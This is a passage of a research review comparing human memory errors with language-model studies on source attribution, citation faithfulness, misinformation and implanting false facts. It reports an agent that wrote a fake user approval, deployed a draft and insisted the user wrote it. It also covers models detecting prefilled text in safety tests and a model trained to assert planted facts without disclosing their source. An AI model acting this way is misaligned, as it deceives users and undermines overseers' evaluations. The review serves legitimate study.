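Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, though Anthropic has since replaced the ones that did best. The main test used harmless choices, such as whether one prefers indie games or blockbusters, since a model might disown a villainous statement just for being villainous. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring the opposite answer and asked the model whether any of its earlier words came from someone else.

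Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched reply. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything odd, as in 28% of cases where the insertion was an earlier reply. Many of these returns may not require the model to judge who wrote the text, because a model with a stable preference tends to restate it regardless of the preceding text.

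Detection depended largely on style. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but did not consistently return to their own preference more often. Detection fell when the inserted text imitated the target model's own replies. A model that relies on style makes something like the quick judgements in the 1993 framework, though it judges the qualities of text still in its context, not those of a memory.

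In coding tasks, models often relied on poorer evidence. Some, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a successful attempt as their own than a failed one. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts, a bias as strong as that of the Gemma models and in the same direction. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags as a clue, but the testing software had accidentally added those tags to GPT-5.2's messages.

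A more controlled test placed original and replaced replies in the same conversations. Given a random original and a random replacement, Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 14 models, rated the replacement as more suspect about 80% of the time. But when models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned a replaced reply, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Wang and colleagues consider even this much awareness a problem for safety tests that rely on prefilling, because a model may behave differently if it can tell that it didn't write the earlier text.

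### When the model's words become the user's

A model can also mistake its own words for the user's. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes how Dwyer, a programmer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude Code listed them, then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, it insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

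This looks just like a failure of reality monitoring, but in *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), which collects similar cases from other people, Dwyer later suggested that the software around the model had labelled the model's text as the user's. If so, the model correctly read a mislabelled context. Others reported the same problem with different models and interfaces, often near the limit of a long context, which would be more consistent with a fault in the model.

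The model might also have generated the marker that opens a user's turn, continued in the user's voice, and later mistaken that text for the user's. A record of the raw context that shows which markers the model generated would distinguish these explanations.

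## Asking a model where an answer came from

Dwyer wanted to know who had written a sentence, but people more often want to know where a fact came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) begins with a traveller who asked Air Canada's chatbot about a refund for a bereavement fare. The chatbot said that the traveller had 90 days to claim it. No such rule existed, and the airline refused the refund, though it was later found liable for the mistake. It would have helped to know whether the chatbot had read the rule in a policy document in its context or produced it from its weights. If an answer came from the weights, a further question is which text the model learned it from.

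### Paris from a document, Paris from memory

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models directly where their answers came from. They gave four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted the models' own knowledge. After each answer, they asked whether it had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

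| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues started from 155 facts, including capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each fact had one true document, two false ones, two about a different subject and two that contained no fact. All seven had the same number of tokens, so the stored keys and values from one run would fit exactly into another. The researchers kept only the runs that followed the pattern in the table, usually 92% to 100% of them, so their results explain how a model arrives at such a report but don't measure how often its reports are right.

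A model might report where its answer came from by looking at the document again. To test this, researchers had a model read that the capital was Tokyo and answer "Tokyo". They then deleted the document's keys and values, or replaced them with those of an unrelated fact, and left those of the question and answer unchanged. The reports did not change in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the new document when asked. After a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a sentence that named Paris did not change its report either.

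The model might also judge its answer against what it knows, and conclude that "Tokyo" must have come from the document because it is wrong. To rule this out as a full explanation, Afendulev and colleagues paired runs that had both ended in "Paris", one with a document that named Paris and one without. They copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the document in place. The words were identical, so a judgement based on knowledge should have stayed the same. Instead, every report switched to match the run that had supplied the keys and values. When they repeated the experiment with paragraphs from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of reports switched.

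Answering must therefore leave information about the answer's source, called a source trace, in the stored question and answer. In three of the four models, this trace was mostly in the question. Swapping the question alone changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while swapping the answer alone changed at most 3%. These models had computed that part of the trace before they began their answers.

The trace also has a fairly simple form. In each layer, Afendulev and colleagues subtracted the average stored values of runs with an irrelevant document from those of runs with a true one, and then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference:

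$$d = \overline{V}_{\text{true}} - \overline{V}_{\text{irrelevant}}, \qquad V' = V \pm \alpha d.$$

Here $V$ stands for the values stored for the question or the answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With $\alpha = 3$, the change reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports in the two smaller models, while random changes of the same size reversed about 1% at most. The difference $d$ came from some types of fact, such as capitals, but also worked on others, such as composers. Making the same change while a model was still answering often changed the answer itself. With this change, models that would have followed the document answered from memory in 51% or 71% of cases, depending on the model, despite instructions to follow it.

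A component that determines nearly every report looks a lot like the source label that human memories lack in Johnson and Raye's account. But the difference $d$ compares runs in which the document stated the answer with runs in which it did not, so the component could record that the document covered the question, that the model took the answer from it, or both. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open. The distinction matters for the first row of the table, where the model named the document as its source. The experiment used only facts that each model could state without help, so a model that read "The capital of France is Paris" would have said "Paris" anyway, and the document may have contributed nothing to the answer.

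### Reading the source from outside

Brink and colleagues looked for the source of an answer in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. They took passages from Wikipedia and used three versions of a test to check whether the model could supply a name from each passage without seeing it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence about the passage from its weights. If it failed all three versions, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

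They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell the two cases apart. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with around 25,000 examples each. The best probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that gives both kinds of answer equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carried some information, but far too little to explain the probes' success.

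The probes also reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.99 on two other sets of questions. However, in one set every answer was in the accompanying passage, and the other set had no passages, so a probe that only detected the presence of a relevant passage would have done just as well. A control with unrelated passages showed that the probe did not simply detect any passage, since it still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory.

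The source is harder to identify when the answer is in both the prompt and the model's memory, or when the two disagree. Brink and colleagues tested the probes on prompts that contradicted what the model knew, where the model sometimes followed the prompt and sometimes its memory. The scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.81. They beat an earlier probe designed for such conflicts, but the drop suggests that the original scores partly reflected whether the passage contained the name, not whether the model used it.

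*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on cases where the document and the weights agree. Its method, Computational Reality Monitoring, is named after the human ability. It compares a model's internal activity with and without a passage and reduces the difference in each layer to a single number. A classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the passage was in the model's training data. The paper reports tests of nine models on 250 Wikipedia passages each. The method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen passage from outside it, was 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.60.

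A model that saw a passage in training can still answer by reading it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method cannot establish the source of any particular answer. The method may not even detect training data, because the classifier may have learned to tell older articles from newer ones. They counted passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as new, but the models date from 2024 and were probably trained on much later copies of Wikipedia. On a benchmark that draws both groups from the same collection, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.55, about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a confound in the benchmark, but the same result would be expected if article age explained much of the earlier success.

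### When the model has to say so

A trace that a probe can read is of little use to someone who can only ask the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models tell users what influenced their answers. The researchers asked eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. They also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if a model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion but at most once in the four attempts without it. If the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, they did not count the suggestion as influential.

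Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the influential suggestions, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, the figures were 55% and 23%. The sensitivity measure d′, which is 0 when a model acknowledges both kinds of suggestion equally often, was about 0.2 for GPT-5 mini and 0.9 for GPT-5.5. A user who saw only the influential suggestions would have thought GPT-5 mini the most honest of the eleven, although it barely distinguished them from the others.

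The models may have had the information and left it out. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to admit in its reasoning, which users often do not see, when a suggestion had influenced its answer. Its reasoning became fairly accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions) of 0.74. In its final answers, balanced accuracy was still 0.50, the same as guessing. When they instead trained four open models directly on the final statement, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

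It is unclear whether these models learned to read a source trace. Simply crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom reach a wrong suggested answer on their own. The trained models did more than this, since they could also tell which of the matching suggestions had influenced the answer. But they could have done so by estimating whether they would have got the answer without help. Training on user suggestions alone also made reports about other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages, less accurate, whereas a general ability to read a trace should have improved them all.

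Citations raise the same problem, because when a system with retrieval cites a passage, readers naturally assume that the claim came from it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing a date or other value in every retrieved passage that contained it and asking the question again. They counted a claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it still gave the old one. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest of the six open models tested, 1.2% of claims came from memory, compared with 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as to claims that came from the passages.

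An earlier version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, and the rates were about twice as high, apparently because the models were reading some of the "remembered" values in the titles.

The rates also depend on how implausible the new value is. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory for 4.6% of claims when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, but for 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects a passage that looks wrong. It is less informative about ordinary use, where the passage and the weights usually agree and either could have supplied the answer.

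The largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, often gave a better answer than the test had allowed for. In 140 of its 420 scored answers, it gave both the date in the passage and the original date from memory, and added that the source seemed to be wrong. These answers accurately reported where each date came from, although the model hadn't been asked to do so. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once. The larger model gave only the original date in another 56 answers, so the original date appeared in nearly half of the 420.

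Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That explains the result well for ordinary use, but not for this test, where the cited passage never contained the remembered value. Here the checker was bad at noticing a wrong date, which directly comparing the date in the claim with the date in the passage would have caught.

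Models that answer more accurately do not necessarily cite their sources more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Search agents trained with rewards for correct answers cited no more faithfully than the model they started from, and one was slightly less faithful.

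### Source amnesia

When a model answers from its weights, asking where the answer came from means asking which text the model learned it from. Berberette and colleagues compare invented citations to human source amnesia, citing a 1984 study by Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan. In that study, one of two people read invented facts about famous and unknown individuals to patients with memory disorders. The patients later recalled some of the facts but often did not remember that either person had told them, and thought they were guessing or had learned the fact somewhere else. Healthy people tested after a longer delay, when they too had forgotten many of the facts, sometimes confused the two speakers but usually remembered that the fact came from the experiment.

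Each patient had heard a fact from a particular person on a particular occasion, so the experimenters knew the correct source. LLaMA-2's description of detritivores probably draws on a great many texts, so it has no single correct source. The model could have cited a supporting text as a reference for the reader, but that would not be a memory of where it learned the fact.

The comparison would be fairer for a fact that appeared in only one document. Even then, training rewards a model for connecting the fact with the document only if that helps it predict the next token. When the source's name is missing from the text or far from the fact, the model may never form the connection. The model would then be more like someone who was never told who was speaking than like a patient who has lost a memory.

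Berberette and colleagues also imagine a model that answers a medical question with details from a novel because it cannot distinguish medical literature from fiction. This comparison is more promising because it requires the model to retain only what kind of text a fact came from, but they give no actual example.

### What the weights keep about origins

A model's weights can hold some information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on six successive sets of facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing the names with random strings so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then averaged the model's internal activity for the people in each set. Along one direction, the six averages lined up in the order of training. A probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with about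 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on.

After the model's two stages of training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also taught it to report which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names it had not practised on, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is more like a sense of familiarity than a memory of an occasion. Training for longer on one set moved that set towards the "recent" end, and retraining on an old set made it look like the newest. When every person appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time. After further training on all the data mixed together, that signal disappeared, while the signal for people fell to about 63%. The main training of a language model usually mixes its texts, and even a perfect record of their order would not identify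 the document an answer came from.

Some researchers have tried to teach models to connect facts to their sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave a model with 1.1 billion parameters 100,000 short documents, each with its own identifier, about fictitious people. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to cite identifiers and tested it on the other half. The model did badly when the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document. It did much better when the identifier followed every sentence, ranking the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.

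Khalifa and colleagues suspect that an identifier at the end of a document gets linked to the document as a whole rather than to the individual facts in it. This resembles weak binding in human memory.

Citing real documents is harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models on text from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, with each document's title at the end. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct, although its answers scored 65.7% for accuracy. They then added about seven times as much synthetic text, which trained the model to recall facts from titles and titles from facts. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% but hardly changed the accuracy of the answers.

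One of their follow-up tests shows where the connection fails. They trained the model on fictional documents so that it could not have known the titles beforehand, then asked it to name a document's title from either the full text or a question and the model's own answer.

| Training method | Title named from the full document | Title named from the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title at the end | 27.0% | 7.8% |
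| Title at the end, repeated more often | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| With practice linking facts and titles | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Repetition taught the model most of the titles, but only as continuations of the whole text. The titles were stored in the weights, but a fact from the document was not enough to retrieve them. This is the closest result in these experiments to human source amnesia, because the right cue can recover the source. The practice gave the model another way to retrieve it. The model was not just guessing a title that sounded right. On average, 207 of the 6,822 titles were closer in meaning to the question and answer than the correct one was, and even when the title was a poor clue, about 40% of the citations were correct.

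Ordinary models can sometimes cite the right source when titles are easy to guess. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to cite its sources without searching, and 23% of its citations were correct for questions based on Wikipedia, where the title is often just the name of the question's subject. For questions based on scientific papers, its answers were 93% accurate but none of its citations were correct. The comparison with the Qwen models is a little unfair, because the experiment restricted those models to existing titles and could not do the same for GPT-4.1. Each question also had only one correct paper, so citing another paper that supported the answer would have counted as an error.

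An invented article is not necessarily a forgotten one, since a model can produce a plausible reference whether or not it has any trace of a source. Huang and colleagues mention earlier studies in which 86% to 91.4% of the references that models gave were fabricated and 24% to 46% of the few real ones were misattributed. To show that a particular invention was source amnesia, a researcher would have to recover the true source from the same model with a better cue, as happened with the repeated titles when the full document was the cue. Without that evidence, the invented article is better described as a confabulation.

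### News credited to the wrong outlet

A news article, unlike a common fact, usually has one original publisher, so it is easy to check whether a chatbot credits it correctly. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025), a study for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested eight chatbots that could search the web on ten articles from each of 20 publishers. Given an excerpt from each article, the chatbots had to provide its headline, publisher, date and a link. They answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

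Developers have since replaced these models, so the error rates may well be different now. The errors also have a different cause from an invented reference for a textbook fact, because these chatbots could search for the source instead of having to recall it. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

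## Misleading questions and implanted facts

Confusing two sources matters mainly when one is wrong, as when a witness mistakes a questioner's false suggestion for something they saw. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1970s, first by asking leading questions and later by persuading people that they had experienced whole events that never happened. Researchers can put a false statement in a language model's context or train it into the weights, and the two methods have very different results.

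### "Did you see any broken glass?"

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 mph on average, compared with 34.0 mph for "hit" and 31.8 mph for "contacted". The students had little idea of the true speeds. Four of the films showed staged crashes, and the average estimate was 37.7 mph for one at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph.

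Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student who was unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph might choose based on the verb, with no change in memory. Or the verb might change the memory, so that the student pictured a worse crash.

To find out, they showed another film to 150 students. Fifty heard the question with "smashed", fifty heard it with "hit", and fifty heard no question about speed. A week later, all had to say whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, against 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the others. Higher speed estimates did not fully explain the difference. Among students who had given similar estimates, those who heard "smashed" still said yes more often, by about 12 percentage points on average.

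Loftus and Palmer concluded that the film and the later question had merged into one memory. The result favours that account, since nobody had mentioned glass. But a student who had forgotten whether there was any glass might remember the word "smashed" and reasonably guess that there was.

Later experiments planted the false detail itself, such as the yield sign the witnesses reported. Psychologists call the result the misinformation effect. People who encounter false information after an event report it as part of the event more often than people who do not.

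### The hammer and the screwdriver

In a typical experiment, people see slides of a man holding a hammer and then read an account that mentions a screwdriver. When asked which of the two they saw, they pick the hammer less often than people whose account mentioned only a "tool". In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected that this difference could arise even if the account had no effect on anyone's memory of the hammer.

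Suppose that a share $m$ of people remember the hammer and the rest do not. Without a misleading account, the rest guess, and half of them are right. With one, a share $s$ of the people who have forgotten the hammer remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. The shares of correct answers are then

$$\text{not misled} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m), \qquad \text{misled} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)(1-s).$$

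If $m$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.5, accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, even though the same number of people remember the hammer. It falls further if some people remember both tools but assume the experimenter's account is right.

McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test to a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. People who had forgotten the hammer now had to guess, even if they had read about a screwdriver, so reading about it could lower accuracy only by damaging the memory of the hammer. The misled people did as well as the others.

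Defenders of the memory account replied that the new test could miss small memory losses and could not detect a memory that blended features of both tools. The test also leaves out the screwdriver, so it cannot show whether people believe they saw one. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked a yes-or-no question about each item, so a person could accept both.

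The dispute was partly about what counts as a memory error. Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) listed several reasons people might choose the screwdriver. Some may trust the experimenter's material over their own memory (compliance). Others may remember the screwdriver but not that they only read about it (source misattribution), which can happen even if the hammer is still in memory. In others, the account may have altered the original memory.

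### Lost in the mall

In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to implant the memory of an entire false event. They gave 24 people four stories from their childhood and said that an older relative had supplied them all, but the researchers had invented one, about getting lost in a shopping mall. After a written survey and two interviews, six people (25%) reported a full or partial memory of the invented event.

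Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. They excluded another 63 because a relative said they might really have got lost. Researchers who read the responses found a false memory in 15% of participants at the written stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. One participant who at first remembered nothing later pictured the old lady who had helped, with grey hair and a navy skirt.

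The participants themselves reported fewer memories. At the end, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. When they learned that one story was false, 85% correctly identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin then reanalysed the same interviews, as Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) recount in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* People whom Murphy and colleagues had judged to have a false memory explicitly recalled an average of only 1.47 of the story's six core details. About half of them described something that might really have happened, such as getting lost in a different shop. When Andrews and Brewin excluded those people and applied stricter criteria to the rest, the false memory rate fell to 4%.

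Kimberley Wade and colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that the stricter criteria also exclude genuine false memories, because people build false memories partly from real ones. If remembering is reconstruction, false memories should contain parts of real ones. Neither coding was very reliable, though. Agreement between coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 in the replication and as low as 0.49 in the reanalysis. The safest conclusion is that the procedure led most people to accept that the event happened and a much smaller number to feel that they remembered it.

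Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* that chatbots can also induce false memories in people. A chatbot interviewer misled witnesses on 36.4% of critical questions, compared with 10.8% in a control group. The study tested the witnesses' memory, not the chatbot's.

### False statements in the context

Researchers who study how a language model responds to a user's false claim usually keep only questions that the model answers correctly without help, so that ignorance alone can't explain a wrong answer.

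In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave six models a paragraph that argued for a wrong answer, either in a user's turn or in one of the model's own. Five of the six accepted the falsehood more often when it came from the user. Every model accepted it more often still when the paragraph had a user turn to itself, apart from the question. The increase was 5 to 8 percentage points in most cases and 22 in Mistral 7B. If models were confusing the user's words with their own, this clearer marking should have made them accept the falsehood less often.

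The preference for the user seems to come from training models to follow instructions. Han, Jang and colleagues also tested four models before that training, and all four were most easily misled by text in their own turns. After the training, three of the four were most easily misled by the user. This supports Berberette and colleagues' suspicion that Bard abandoned its correct derivative to please the user.

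The damage a false statement does can be measured more clearly in mathematics. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models problems that the models had already solved once. The models tried the problems again, both without additions and with false equations that a user might write by mistake, such as one with a wrong number or a plus sign in place of a minus. In a further run, the researchers used the prompt to instruct the models to follow everything the user supplied.

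| Model | Problem alone | With false equations | With false equations and told to follow them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96% | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen2 72B | 95% | 73% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 77% | 26% | 33% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 86% | 82% |

Telling the models to follow the equations changed their accuracy by at most about 7 points, so they were probably treating the equations as instructions already. This is understandable, since a person who includes an equation with a problem usually wants it used. Even when told to correct any errors, most of the models did little better. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

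Models may also let a false premise stand in a routine request, even if they correct it when it appears on its own. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) attributes this finding to *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026). People who answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark make much the same mistake.

Models differ widely in how well they recognise false passages when asked about them directly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, generated more than 10 million false passages to test this. On simple factual errors about things the models knew, GPT-4o recognised 91% of the passages as false, Llama 3 70B recognised 75% and Llama 3 8B recognised 19%. When a model did not know the fact, its rate was only 2 to 13 percentage points lower.

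These rates are hard to interpret because they cover only false passages. Calculating d′ also requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often a model calls a true passage false. Qwen2.5 3B caught 73% of the false passages and the larger Qwen2.5 7B caught 14%, which looks more like a difference in their readiness to say "false" than in their knowledge.

### Asking again in a new conversation

McCloskey and Zaragoza needed an indirect test because an experimenter cannot return a witness to their state before the misleading account. With a language model, the experimenter can simply ask the question again in a new conversation. The weights are the same and the false statement is no longer in the context, so each possible answer has the same probability as it did at the start.

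The first column of the table shows the expected result. Feng and colleagues did not run those trials as a follow-up, but the order of separate conversations makes no difference to a model whose weights are fixed. The models scored 72% to 98% rather than 100% because their answers vary between attempts and some of their original successes were partly luck. An experimenter who asks only once before and once after the false statement could mistake this variation for lasting damage. Products that save notes between conversations are an exception because the notes may contain the false statement.

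The test mostly shows that a misleading prompt does not alter the model's long-term knowledge, which already follows from how the models work. It does not show whether, during the conversation, the model is going along with the user or temporarily treating the falsehood as something it knows.

The evidence suggests that ordinary models go along with false facts without believing them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in the instructions that Qwen3-8B reads before the user's message. On simple questions, the model answered as if the fact were true without mentioning the instructions only 9% of the time. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from. A witness doing the same would say "screwdriver" and add that this detail came from the account.

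Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These were much more common when the model processed a false fact than when it had no fact to consider. The model usually did not assert the false facts itself, so this test used answers written by another model, and some of the effect may have been a reaction to text it had not written. The results were similar, however, when the model had read only the instructions.

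Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from tests of Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. They had another model write 20 prompts that presented a false fact as convincingly as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Llama then used the false fact when writing code or making estimates, but often gave it up when another model argued against it.

A model can learn to treat false statements in its prompt as true. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts. Each document began with its fact inside a special tag. They then put false facts that the model had not been trained on inside the tag. The model answered simple questions as if these facts were true, without mentioning the tag, 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. It sometimes invented authorities to support the fact and dismissed the truth as outdated,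 and words like "false" no longer appeared more often in its internal activity.

Without the tag, this model would still have its old knowledge of a fact it had never trained on. It is therefore closer than an ordinary model to the witness who remembers the hammer but sincerely reports a screwdriver, though it resembles that witness only in behaviour. Part of the study rewarded the model directly for not mentioning the tag, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes their main measure harder to trust.

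### Facts trained into the weights

False facts in a model's weights pass the new-conversation test because they remain when the context is empty. Researchers usually implant them by having a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, then training the target model on those documents. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts one at a time, using 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

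One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Besides asking the model about cakes, researchers had it write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. The false temperature carried over into such tasks. Another model, taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

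The models also stuck to most of the implanted facts when challenged. Telling them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles made little difference. In debates with a second model, the trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented documents.

Success depended on how plausible the fact was. Technical falsehoods and invented recent events held up well, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. The model implanted with a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The model had evidently kept its earlier knowledge, as McCloskey and Zaragoza thought their witnesses had. Results for facts dated after the models' original training are less informative, because the model already treated many of the false versions as likely before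 it was trained on them.

Plausibility matters in people too. Szojka and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Kathy Pezdek and Danelle Hodge, who suggested to children that they had once got lost in a mall or received an enema. Most children remembered neither, but far more accepted the mall than the enema. The model and the children behave similarly here, but the causes may well differ, since a child can draw on stories about getting lost to fill in the event, while a model has to learn a fact despite all the training text that contradicts it.

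Sutradhar and Roger found that training models on documents about a single false fact also made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. Their model with the tag kept most of this ability.

### When the answer is right and the decision is wrong

People can accept a correction and still use the false information. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said there were oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked, for example, why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A correction works better if it supplies another cause for the fire, probably because the fire is otherwise left unexplained.

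Tian and Rizoiu looked for something similar in language models. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each altered capital. They then tested the models with a guessing game that used a board of eight cities. The model answered seven questions, each asking something like whether the capital of France was among a given four of the cities. A rule then picked the city that best fitted the answers, and it could still find the right city if one answer was wrong. Since the rule never changed, any change in the choices came from the model.

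When the models had to choose directly between the two capitals, they preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, depending on the model. This was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for the same models after training on the true capitals, so the false fact had barely spread beyond the direct answer. False facts did spread in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, and a main reason was the variety of the documents. A model that has seen a claim in only a few fixed forms may have learned little beyond those forms.

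Models that answered a direct question correctly could also switch to the false answer. After training on half as many false statements, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 on which the other model did. The training had almost erased the smallest model's preference for the true capital in these cases, but a direct question doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers its answer.

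In one experiment on correction, the researchers trained a model on false statements in place of the true ones, then on the true ones. After the correction, it gave the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose correctly on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than picking a city at random. A model given the same true statements without the false training chose correctly on 88.4% of boards.

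This result is less like the warehouse study than it seems. Johnson and Seifert's participants made errors that used the false information, while the corrected model chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. It also did badly on questions where both capitals were on the same side, so that either belief would have led to the same answer. It seems to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model chose correctly on 82.7% of boards, and false training left no consistent disadvantage. The collapse also depended on false training in only one model, since others lost the ability after correction even without it.

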